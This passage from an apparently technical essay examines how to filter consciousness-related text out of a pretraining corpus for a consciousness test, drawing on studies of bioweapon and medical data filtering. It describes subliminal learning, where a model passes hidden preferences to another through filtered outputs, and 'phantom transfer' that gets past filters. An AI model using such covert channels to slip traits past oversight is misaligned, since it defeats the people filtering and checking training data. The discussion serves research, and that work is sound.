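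News looks less affected in the LIWC table, mainly because reporters rarely write "I". Its share of emotion words is only about a fifth lower than that of novels. News stories report that politicians are concerned, families are grieving and markets fear inflation. Academic writing almost never uses some mental verbs. Only 1% of the uses of "guess" in COCA come from academic texts, compared with 36% from film and television. However, "consider" and "experience" are more common in informative writing than in fiction, so a level 4 filter would still remove plenty.

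Encyclopedias, manuals, code and mathematics should all contain fewer emotion words than news, but a filter could still remove some of each. An encyclopedia article on a mineral may pass at every level, but a biography has to mention what its subject believed or wanted. Manuals sometimes tell the reader to listen or feel for the click as a plug locks into place. Mathematicians write "we see that" and "we want to show", which a literal filter would delete at level 4. They also use $i$ for the square root of minus one, and programmers use it to count the passes through a loop. If a level 5 filter banned the word "I" and ignored capitals, it would delete a large part of the world's code. A case-sensitive filter would keep that code but would still delete text that mentions World War I.

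These false alarms are fairly easy to fix one at a time. The imbalance between kinds of text is harder to fix, because it follows from the definition of the level, not from a faulty filter. A level 4 corpus built by deleting documents would contain plenty of code, tables and technical reference and almost no conversation, even though the test is a conversation.

### Counting concepts instead of words

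Labels that describe what a passage is about could measure level 2 better than a word list could. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) provides such labels for part of FineWeb-Edu, covering 14.9 million documents and 10.18 billion tokens. Software split the documents into 95.5 million chunks averaging about 107 tokens and assigned an average of 14.7 labels per chunk from a library of 16,790 concepts. The labels cover a chunk's main content, its tone, the people and places it names, and the type of document.

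The most common labels don't help much in estimating how much writing would be affected. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of chunks and "Informational" to 79.82%, but a matter-of-fact sentence can report that somebody was in pain. A more helpful published figure is that "Christianity" and "Religion" occur together on about 2.2 million chunks, or 2.3% of the total. Wide level 2 removes religious writing about the soul leaving the body, so 2.3% is a rough lower limit on how much religious text a developer would have to check. Most of that text would presumably survive, since a parish history, for example, needn't mention souls.

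Monson doesn't report shares for emotion, perception or consciousness, but anyone can work out the share for any concept in the library. The release includes a table of how often each pair of concepts occurs together, and its diagonal gives the number of chunks containing each concept. A developer could look up the relevant labels in an afternoon, then read a few hundred chunks to see what kinds of text had those labels.

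The answer would still be approximate. Monson's dataset card, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)*, warns that the machine-generated labels contain errors, especially for rarer concepts, which probably include consciousness. The labels also describe a chunk's main subject, so if a recipe included a single sentence about what it is like to taste coffee, they would probably miss it. The labels could give a first estimate for levels 1 and 2, but they would greatly understate levels 3 to 5, where most of the target text is passing mentions.

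FineWeb-Edu is also an unusually dry sample of the web, because its makers selected pages for educational value. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared its vocabulary with that of C4, an older and less selective web corpus. FineWeb-Edu was closer to the wording of school science questions, and C4 was closer to that of questions about social situations. The share of affected text measured on FineWeb-Edu would therefore probably be too low for a general corpus. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) labelled a broader collection of 1.5 trillion tokens that also includes scientific writing and code. Its labels would allow a fairer comparison between kinds of text.

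### Would another language be cleaner?

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard argue that every language has words or set expressions for about 65 basic meanings, from which speakers can build all the others. These include THINK, KNOW, WANT, FEEL, SEE and HEAR. If they are right, a developer could not skip most of the filtering by training on a language with no words for mental states, because no such language exists.

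The main criticism is that many languages don't divide up the mind this way. In Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea, a single verb covers knowing, thinking, seeing, hearing and feeling, and speakers add a word such as "eye" or "ear" when they need to be specific. Wierzbicka and Goddard reply that a verb like this has several separate meanings, which speakers can tell apart by grammar and context. Critics answer that a theory is very hard to refute if its defenders can split one word into as many meanings as they need.

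The dispute makes little difference to a developer. Kalam speakers still talk about what they see and know, whether or not they have a separate word for each, so Kalam text would still contain talk of mental states. It might even be harder to filter, since a developer working at level 3 would want to remove the verb where it means "feel" and keep it where it means "see". Very few languages have enough written text to train a capable model, and those that do, such as Spanish and Chinese, also have large literatures about the mind. Spanish also makes level 5 harder, because a search for "yo" ("I") would miss "quiero", which means "I want".

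## Filtering the corpus, and how well filters work

Filters can remove a well-defined subject from a training corpus using a small fraction of the compute used for training, and models trained on the remaining text show little knowledge of that subject. The best evidence comes from biology and medicine, which have distinctive vocabularies. Explicit talk of consciousness is harder to filter because much of it uses ordinary words. The test also requires more complete removal, since a model that fails a medical exam may have been trained on thousands of medical pages.

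### Keyword lists

The simplest filter flags documents that contain enough words from a list. Ordinary processors can run it on hundreds of millions of documents at very little cost.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used such a list to remove text about biology that could help someone develop biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and then recheck each term. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses came from these papers rather than from general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus". The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them, and 91.58% of about 410 million web documents passed.

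On labelled test documents, the list had a recall of 98%, but its precision was only 58% on scientific papers and 44% once the researchers added web pages. Many of the documents it wrongly flagged were about Covid, including articles on its economic effects.

A developer could build a level 1 list in the same way. "Qualia" would easily pass the 40% rule, but "feel" would fail it because nearly all of its uses are outside philosophy, so the procedure can't produce a list for level 3. The two-term rule would also be too lenient. It would keep the whole paragraph about the burned hand, which contains only one technical term, "quale". Flagging every document that contains even one listed term would catch that paragraph, but no list could catch "Nobody else could ever know what the pain was like for me" without also catching a lot of ordinary writing.

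Some AI-generated text would get past a keyword list for the same reason. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tested 115 AI models and found that those prone to denying experience avoided the vocabulary of consciousness but kept returning to related themes, such as erasure and in-between spaces. Text like this can end up in pretraining data. Šekrst points out that OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, unlike the Pile, includes chatbot transcripts. A keyword list would miss a chatbot's poem about being erased, though it would catch stock denials that use fixed phrases such as "as an AI language model."

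### Document classifiers

A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to some class. A developer trains it on labelled examples, then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the target text but also more harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier to review the documents that their keyword list had flagged. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model designed for analysing text, on 198,184 documents. Because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, the classifier might have learned to recognise papers instead of the subject. To prevent this, they had one language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and a larger one label about 75,000 web pages.

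They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the classifier removed a document if it gave any part of the text a probability above about 1%. Some removals were strange, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid had cut short and a programmers' discussion of how to protect their code from being copied. Running both stages over the whole corpus, including preparation, used 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

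The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including a baseline trained in the same way on unfiltered text. For the two filtered versions they studied most, they used only the keyword list on the first 500 billion tokens and deleted every document it flagged. Only one of these versions used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The table below shows the results, including those for a version that used both the keyword list and the classifier throughout. The questions in the second column test the biology that the filters targeted, and the last column is MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either.

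| Filter | Target biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 25.7% | 43.9% |

In this version of the biology test, the models rated each answer separately. When they could compare the four answers side by side, the filtered models scored 34% to 35% and the baseline scored 43%, so the filtered models had kept some useful knowledge or some skill at guessing.

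The crude filter did surprisingly little damage, which is encouraging for a consciousness test, where text the filter misses does more harm than text it removes by mistake. EleutherAI says in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same project, that it came to see removing too little as a more common problem than removing too much.

The filtered models could also use information from the prompt that they hadn't learned in training. When given a passage containing the answer, they scored close to the baseline. Sutskever's version of the test, in which the tester explains consciousness to the model, depends on this ability.

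The first obstacle to building a classifier for consciousness is the lack of labelled examples. Philosophy papers would be enough for level 1. For level 2, someone would have to label diaries, novels, song lyrics and children's questions, or the classifier would learn to recognise philosophy papers and miss the rest.

Long documents are also harder to filter accurately. A classifier that processes about 8,000 tokens at a time would need about 16 passes to cover a 100,000-word novel. If each pass had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly discard about 15% of harmless novels of that length.

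### Review by a language model

A developer can instead give a large language model a written definition of the target text and ask whether each passage meets it. This suits level 2, which is much easier to define in words than to represent with examples. The instructions could say to keep a hospital report of an unconscious patient but remove a memoir of waking up during surgery.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared this method with cheaper ones in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored their classifiers by F1, a single number that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

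$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so it was tried as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering.

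Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. A language model wrote the test documents, and real web pages may differ from them. The definition of harm may also have been too subtle to express in instructions, though a model could learn it from examples. Both problems are likely to be worse when filtering for consciousness. Readers would disagree about whether "the silence pressed down on her" describes an experience or just sets a scene, and a language model would probably decide such cases inconsistently across millions of passages.

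The study also shows how little a good classifier score guarantees. The researchers finally used the small model alone, and accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, filtering had removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

They had chosen a threshold that caused no significant loss of other abilities. A developer preparing a consciousness test could set it much lower.

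The available computing power limits how much text a large model can review. By the usual rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore use more than three times as much computation to read a corpus as a 6.9-billion-parameter model would use to train on it. It makes more sense to have the large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels.

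### Filtering token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu token by token. Whole documents are a poor unit for filtering because many mix medical and non-medical text. In their measurements, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so removing every document that had any would have discarded most of the corpus. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

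They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and the label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them label all of "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

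Labelling the whole corpus this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels. It combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because the words on either side of "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. The classifier's F1 score on web documents was 0.89.

A developer can either mask the loss on flagged tokens or hide the tokens, and the difference is important for a consciousness test. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Masking a token's loss skips that adjustment, so the model isn't trained to produce the token but still uses it as context for predicting later ones. Hiding a token means masking its loss and also replacing it with a blank marker, so that the model can't use it as context either.

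Suppose that a level 3 filter flags "hurt" and "scared" in "It hurt badly, and I was scared to look at the skin." With masking, the model still receives the full sentence as input and learns that "to look at the skin" can follow "scared". With hiding, it receives "It [blank] badly, and I was [blank] to look at the skin." A sceptic could fairly object that a model trained with masking has processed everything its developers meant to remove, so the test requires hiding or deletion.

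Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. For the largest, they report that hiding tokens caused an effective compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medicine, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. To calculate this, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then used the results of their unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If $C_f$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ is the smaller amount that the unfiltered model would need, then

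$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

The researchers increased the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84. In medicine, then, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. After document filtering, it was about as good as one with 330 million. (Twenty-one million is well below the smallest size they trained, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the data.)

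Loss falls slowly as computation $C$ grows, typically in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ for some small $\alpha$, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that the model had one seven-thousandth of the knowledge. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 19% higher.

The models' answers show the effect more directly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model correctly described contaminated food. The model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The one trained with hiding described a cell dividing, over and over. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

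Rathi and Radford also found that adding even a few random errors to the labels made filtering much less effective. In their tests, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer with an imperfect classifier could partly compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, which removes more harmless text, and then training a larger model.

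Hiding single tokens would work less well for mental vocabulary. A model trained on millions of examples of "she was [blank]" might learn that people have some kind of state the text never names, which is a clue to the missing concept. Level 2 text poses a different problem, because the meaning usually belongs to a whole sentence. "What is it like for you?" contains no single word a filter could sensibly hide.

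Deleting whole sentences avoids both problems, and the study suggests that this is practical. Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier on a language model's labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly less effective. A developer could therefore have a language model label sentences at level 2, train a small classifier on the labels, and delete each flagged sentence.

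### Rewriting instead of deleting

Simple rules can make substitutions such as "unresponsive" for "unconscious", and anyone can inspect the rules afterwards.

More complicated sentences need a language model to rewrite them, and the results are harder to trust. "It hurt badly, and I was scared to look at the skin" has no exact equivalent at level 3. "I didn't look at the skin" keeps the only outward fact but loses the reason for it. "The skin blistered, and I covered it with a towel" reads better, but both details are invented. A model that rewrote millions of sentences would probably invent many such details. At level 2, deletion is often better than rewriting because a sentence about what pain is like may report no outward fact to keep.

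An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows that rewritten text can also fail to suppress a subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce false versions of the target papers, hoping that filtered models trained on them would learn wrong answers. Instead, the models' scores on the target biology often went up. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models find shortcuts in the test. Unlike neutral rewriting, these versions were meant to mislead the models, but text that merely resembles the removed subject might also help a model in a consciousness test.

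The rewriting model would itself have learned about consciousness from people. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preferences by training on its output, even when the output never mentions them. According to EleutherAI's *Research Notes*, this can happen between models that differ in size, design and training corpus. The finding is about preferences, and a concept such as consciousness may not transfer the same way. But a sceptic would raise the possibility that it does, so a developer should rewrite as little as possible with a language model and publish every passage the model changed.

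### Does success with medicine carry over?

Filtering has a worse record with toxic language than with biology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiments in which models trained on less harmful text and then trained to behave safely were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates, but fails for general tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as being abusive.

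Rathi and Radford similarly explain that medical words are unfamiliar to a model trained without medical text, whereas a model trained without toxic text has still been trained on the same words in harmless sentences. They cite earlier evidence that reducing the amount of toxic text in training makes models worse at recognising it. One source, *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, studied 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and found that filtering for toxicity and quality involved a trade-off.

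Level 1 vocabulary, like medical vocabulary, is technical and occurs in few documents, so the existing methods should work about as well on it as they did on text about viruses.

Level 2 falls in between. The idea that nobody else can know what your pain is like is fairly precise, and most documents never state it, which makes filtering easier. But people can express it entirely in common words, so a classifier has to recognise the meaning, and the trained model still has the vocabulary to express the idea. A commenter on *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness* similarly argued that the harder a concept is to define, the harder it is to build a good and cheap filter for it.

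Levels 3 to 5 have little in common with medicine, and neither study removed anything as widespread as the words for emotion and perception. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excluded psychology, psychiatry and mental illness, so their filter wasn't meant to catch the medical writing that deals most with inner life.

A filtered model may also misunderstand a question. In one of their examples, the model trained with hidden tokens was asked how to tell a cold from Covid, and it explained that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It had lost the medical meaning of "cold" and used the everyday one. A tester who asks a scrubbed model whether it "feels" anything should expect the same sort of mistake and check which meanings of "feel" remained in the corpus.

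### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Both studies judged success mainly by how badly the models did on the removed subject. In a consciousness test, each passage the filter misses also matters.

Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as OLMo 2's, and 0.1% of them are target text. A filter would then have 15 billion tokens to remove. The table shows how many it would miss, and how many 100-token passages those would make.

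| Recall | Missed tokens | Missed passages |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 300 million | 3 million |
| 99% | 150 million | 1.5 million |
| 99.9% | 15 million | 150,000 |
| 99.9999% | 15,000 | 150 |

A filter with 99% recall would miss enough text to fill more than a thousand books. A filter with 98% recall, like the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, would miss twice as much.

False alarms are far more numerous but easier to tolerate. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless text, it discards about 150 billion harmless tokens along with 14.85 billion target tokens. Its precision is then only 9%, but it removes just 1.1% of the corpus in total. O'Brien and colleagues deleted 8.42% of their documents with little effect on general knowledge, so a developer could accept several times as many false alarms in exchange for better recall.

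The 1% rate is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the actual rate on its own corpus. Based on the published precision and recall, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* wrongly flagged roughly 70% of the harmless documents in its broader test set, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the paper's training corpus. The test set was full of difficult cases, such as general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged.

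How a developer combines filters matters as much as how good each one is. In the two-stage system, the classifier reviewed only documents that the keyword list had flagged, so it could restore harmless text but couldn't catch target text that the list had missed. If two filters each had 99% recall and made independent mistakes, removing only what both flagged would leave about 300 million target tokens in the corpus. Removing what either flagged would leave 1.5 million, but would raise false alarms to about 300 billion tokens, roughly double those of a single filter.

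On the same assumption, five such filters would leave one or two target tokens in the entire corpus, but in practice their mistakes would overlap. A plainly worded description of a migraine might get past a keyword list, a classifier and a language model, all because it looks like any other page of a novel. If one target passage in a thousand were this hard to detect, 15 million tokens would remain however many filters the developer added.

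A filter would miss less target text if the corpus were smaller or contained less of it to begin with. With the same 0.1% share and 99% recall, a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, would contain 5.5 million missed tokens instead of 150 million. If leaving out fiction, forums and personal blogs before filtering also reduced the share of target text to 0.01%, about 550,000 missed tokens would remain, or 5,500 passages of 100 tokens each.

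## Indirect traces that can carry the concept

Even if a filter removed every passage it targeted, the concept of consciousness could still reach the model through indirect traces, which are remaining text that contains no target passage but still carries information about the concept. The concept could also come from outside the pretraining corpus, for example through a component trained on other data or through the tester's questions.

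Most traces contain only facts about human behaviour, for example that people who burn a hand often drive to a clinic. These facts help a model predict what people do, but they don't include the idea that pain has a quality only the sufferer can know. A developer using the wide version of level 2 can leave them in, because repeating them wouldn't count as a pass. The dangerous traces contain the idea itself, or enough of it for a capable model to work out the rest.

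| Route | Evidence that it works | What it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments in harmless documents | Good, but from other subjects | The concept |
| Surrounding text | Argument only | Mostly behaviour, with some strong hints |
| Inference across documents | Good for concepts the model already has | Possibly the concept |
| Generalising from related sentences | Good for grammar | The means to phrase the idea |
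| Text written by other models | Good between copies of one model, weaker otherwise | Preferences and habits |
| Components trained elsewhere | Good | The concept |
| Post-training data and test prompts | Strong | The concept |

### Fragments in harmless documents

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents. Some contained short passages of French, such as a French saying at the end of an English sentence. Rathi and Radford cite this case because GPT-2 learned some basic French from these passages and could produce it when given a suitable prompt.

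A consciousness filter that classified whole documents would leave similar traces. For example, it could reasonably keep a recipe for coriander soup that includes the line "I sometimes wonder whether coriander tastes the same to you as it does to me," even though that line conveys the idea of private experience. Deleting sentences instead of documents would remove most such traces, leaving only those shorter than a sentence, such as a book title in a shop's stock list.

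The French example shows that a small amount of text can matter, but not how much text about consciousness a model would need. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident that gives a rough idea of how few examples can have an effect. The researchers removed certain objects from the captioned pictures used to train an image-describing system, but their initial search for "toothbrush" missed the spelling "tooth brush". About 20 pictures got through, and the larger system then detected toothbrushes much more often.

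That system included a language model that already had the word "toothbrush" and its meaning, so the 20 examples only had to connect the word to pictures. Teaching a new concept would probably take more examples. But even a filter with 99% recall could miss over a million passages, so a model trained on the filtered text might still see far more than 20.

### What the surrounding text gives away

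Fiction, court judgments and medical reports take it for granted that people have inner lives, even where they don't mention them. Here is an invented news report:

> Before her operation, Mrs Hale received two drugs, one to keep her muscles still and one to keep her unconscious. The dose of the second drug was too low. She felt every cut and could not tell anyone. The surgeon told his team a joke about a parrot, and the next morning Mrs Hale repeated it to him. Her wound healed normally. A court ordered the hospital to pay her £40,000 for her suffering.

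Suppose that a very thorough filter deletes the third sentence and the phrases "to keep her unconscious" and "for her suffering":

> Before her operation Mrs Hale received two drugs. One kept her muscles still, and the dose of the other was too low. The surgeon told his team a joke about a parrot. The next morning Mrs Hale repeated the joke to him. Her wound healed normally. A court ordered the hospital to pay her £40,000.

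A reader can still infer most of the concept of a bad experience. Mrs Hale repeated the joke, so the surgeon's words must have reached her while she lay still. The second drug would presumably have prevented that. The court made the hospital pay even though the wound healed, so something bad seems to have happened to her that left no mark on her body. Together, these inferences suggest a kind of harm that happens inside a person, that nobody else in the room can see, and that a court considers worth £40,000.

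Human readers quickly see what the passage implies because they already have the concept. For a model without it, simpler explanations could be enough. Courts might fine hospitals for every wrong dose, whatever the result, and a tape recorder can also repeat a joke told near it. One such passage is a strong hint, but it wouldn't be enough to rule these explanations out.

Dream reports may reveal more. With the word "dreamed" removed, one might read, "Last night Tom was in Lisbon with his brother, who died in 2009. His wife says Tom never left the bed." The two accounts conflict unless something can happen to Tom that isn't happening in the room. Ghost stories suggest that a person can exist without a body, which is why wide level 2 removes them, but a hotel's website might still mention the guest from 1742 who walks the corridor. Animal cruelty laws forbid a man from hitting his own dog with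 a hammer, though he may hit his own car with one. A model trained on enough legal text could learn which things people treat as able to suffer, even if the reason never appears in the text.

Ordinary dialogue is mostly less revealing. If a character says "I'm fine" and slams the door, a model can learn that people who slam doors often say they are fine, which is a fact about behaviour. The scene hints at inner life only when the story depends on the difference between what the character says and what she feels, as most novels do.

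Berg and colleagues name literature, dialogue and introspective writing as possible sources of the first-person talk of experience they observed in chatbots. One person responding to the LessWrong plan went further, arguing that fiction ties speech to private states such as wondering and deceiving throughout, so removing these ties would substantially change the corpus. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is backed by an experiment. To test them, someone would have to train a model on text like the second version of the Hale report and check what it learned. Until someone does, critics can always point to another trace of this kind.

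### Inference across many documents

Many weak hints can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that each passage is 1% more likely if people have hidden inner states than if they don't, and that the passages are independent of each other. By Bayes' rule, reading $n$ of them multiplies the odds in favour of hidden inner states by

$$1.01^n$$

After a thousand passages, the odds are about 21,000 times higher. But the calculation assumes that the reader has already thought of the hypothesis. If a model cannot represent "people have hidden inner states", the evidence cannot raise the odds it gives to that hypothesis. So the main uncertainty about this route is whether a model can form the hypothesis.

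In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine scattered evidence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, so the model couldn't guess from a close neighbour. The researchers asked the model which city a code name stood for, without including any of the statements in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. It gave the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick out a typical local food, it gave the correct one a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

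The models did worse when nothing in the data had a name. In one task, each document contained three pairs of numbers produced by one of two arithmetic rules, and nothing indicated that there were two rules. GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked afterwards to identify both rules in a multiple-choice question. This task is the closer comparison because a concept removed from a corpus wouldn't have a code name either.

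In all these tasks, the models also had relevant knowledge from pretraining. GPT-3.5's training data included plenty about Paris, so the model only had to infer that City 50337 was Paris. A model trained without any text about Paris might still have located the city on a map, but it couldn't have answered questions about what people eat there. Similarly, a scrubbed model might infer that something inside people affects what they do and matters to courts, without getting any idea of what having an experience is like.

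Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. That is only mildly reassuring now, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they tried both, and today's models are much more capable than either. The effect was also less reliable in smaller models. A three-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't reconstruct a missing concept from scattered hints, but it may also be too weak to be worth questioning. A trillion-parameter model would be more interesting to question, but it would be harder to keep the concept out of it.

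Later work involves something closer to self-report. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the finding that models fine-tuned to display a behaviour can infer the pattern from the examples and describe it. A model fine-tuned to hesitate before difficult answers might therefore say that it hesitates. The statement would be true and not copied from the training text, but it would describe a pattern in the training data and needn't involve any experience.

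### Generalising from related sentences

Linguists have already run an experiment much like the preparation of a scrubbed corpus. In Filtered Corpus Training, Patil and colleagues (2024) deleted the sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction from a corpus, trained a new model on the rest, and tested whether it had learned the construction anyway. They did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. The test used pairs of sentences such as "The boys hurt themselves" and "The boys hurt himself", and the model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The models could still learn without the deleted sentences, and Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, describe the effects of removing them as generally modest. (For a few phenomena, the filter removed the construction only where it occurred with the words used in the test, so those models still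 had other examples.)

Dai and colleagues tried to find which of the remaining sentences the model had learned from. They used the same phenomena and models of about 67 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they estimated how strongly each training sentence had pushed the model towards the grammatical choice. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the others (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again from scratch. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five phenomena with enough examples to compare, it also fell further than when they deleted 60,000 sentences containing the construction.

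The influential sentences resembled the missing construction mainly in structure. They met some or all of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random sentences (the median across phenomena), but their score for shared vocabulary was only 15% to 33% higher. If traces of the concept of consciousness work the same way, a developer who searches the corpus for suspicious words will miss most of them. Dai and colleagues' method might find them by ranking sentences according to how strongly they push a model towards an answer that would pass. This would take a lot of computation on a large corpus, and the developer would have to choose the answer beforehand.

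Models don't always generalise this well. Dai and colleagues report that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba et al., 2024) found only weak generalisation, and they also cite several studies in which it failed for particular constructions.

Grammar is a fair analogy for some of what a scrubbed model would have to do. A level 2 corpus could contain "The soup tastes salty to Ana" and "Does this soup taste the same as yesterday's?" A model could very probably learn from sentences like these to form and understand "Does the soup taste the same to Ana as it does to Ben?", which would let it phrase the puzzle without ever having read it.

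The analogy is weaker for the puzzle itself. Grammatical rules affect huge numbers of ordinary sentences, so there is plenty of evidence for them, and the model only had to prefer one of two sentences that someone else had written. The grammar of "taste" doesn't explain why someone might think no test could ever settle whether Ana and Ben taste the same thing. A tester should therefore give a model little credit for producing the question about the soup, and more for explaining unprompted why comparing Ana's and Ben's answers wouldn't settle it.

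### Text written by other models

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. In the usual experiment, they tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal. Text written by existing chatbots could similarly pass on a habit of claiming or denying feelings, even after a developer has filtered out every mention of them.

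Cloud and colleagues concluded that, with number sequences, this requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. They also argued from theory that if two models start with identical parameters, training one on the other's output tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the other's. There is no reason to expect this when the starting parameters differ. A scrubbed model starts from its own random parameters, so on this account it should be safe.

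Newer results show that the protection is incomplete. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small models and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student. The last column gives the median percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal among students that met this criterion.

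| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the signal lay in how often the teacher's answers began with each number. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another.

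The amount of data matters too. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all its parameters freely, but 87% of the time when they restricted the adjustment to a very simple form. Unrestricted training needed far more data to produce the effect. Pretraining usually adjusts all parameters, which should weaken the effect, but it also uses so much text that a corpus with a lot of chatbot writing could still produce it to some degree.

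It is less clear that a concept could be passed on this way, because none of this work shows a student model acquiring a concept it lacked. The students in the owl and cat experiments already had those concepts, and training only changed how much they favoured the animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions can improve a student's ability to count letters, but teacher and student were the same model, which could already do the task 26.6% of the time. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used ten traits, including six emotions, to study why the effect transfers poorly between models. It attributes the poor transfer to features of a model's internals that other models don't share.

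Ordinary prose is a bigger risk than numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference. An unrelated model trained on the remaining answers can still acquire it. But Feng and colleagues explain that people and language models can often find subtle signs of the preference by reading the answers. These signs are more like the hints in the Hale report than a secret code, and a better filter could catch some of them.

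A model can also influence a student without writing anything. In another method that Feng and colleagues studied, a teacher with a preference scores pairs of existing answers, and the student trains on the pairs that best fit the preference. A consciousness filter also selects text, but any pattern this leaves seems unlikely to matter much, because the method deliberately picks pairs that favour the preference, while the filter does roughly the opposite.

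The simplest way to block this route is to leave out text written after chatbots came into wide use. The Pile already meets this condition. But a model trained this way would know nothing about recent events and have less text to learn from.

### Components trained elsewhere

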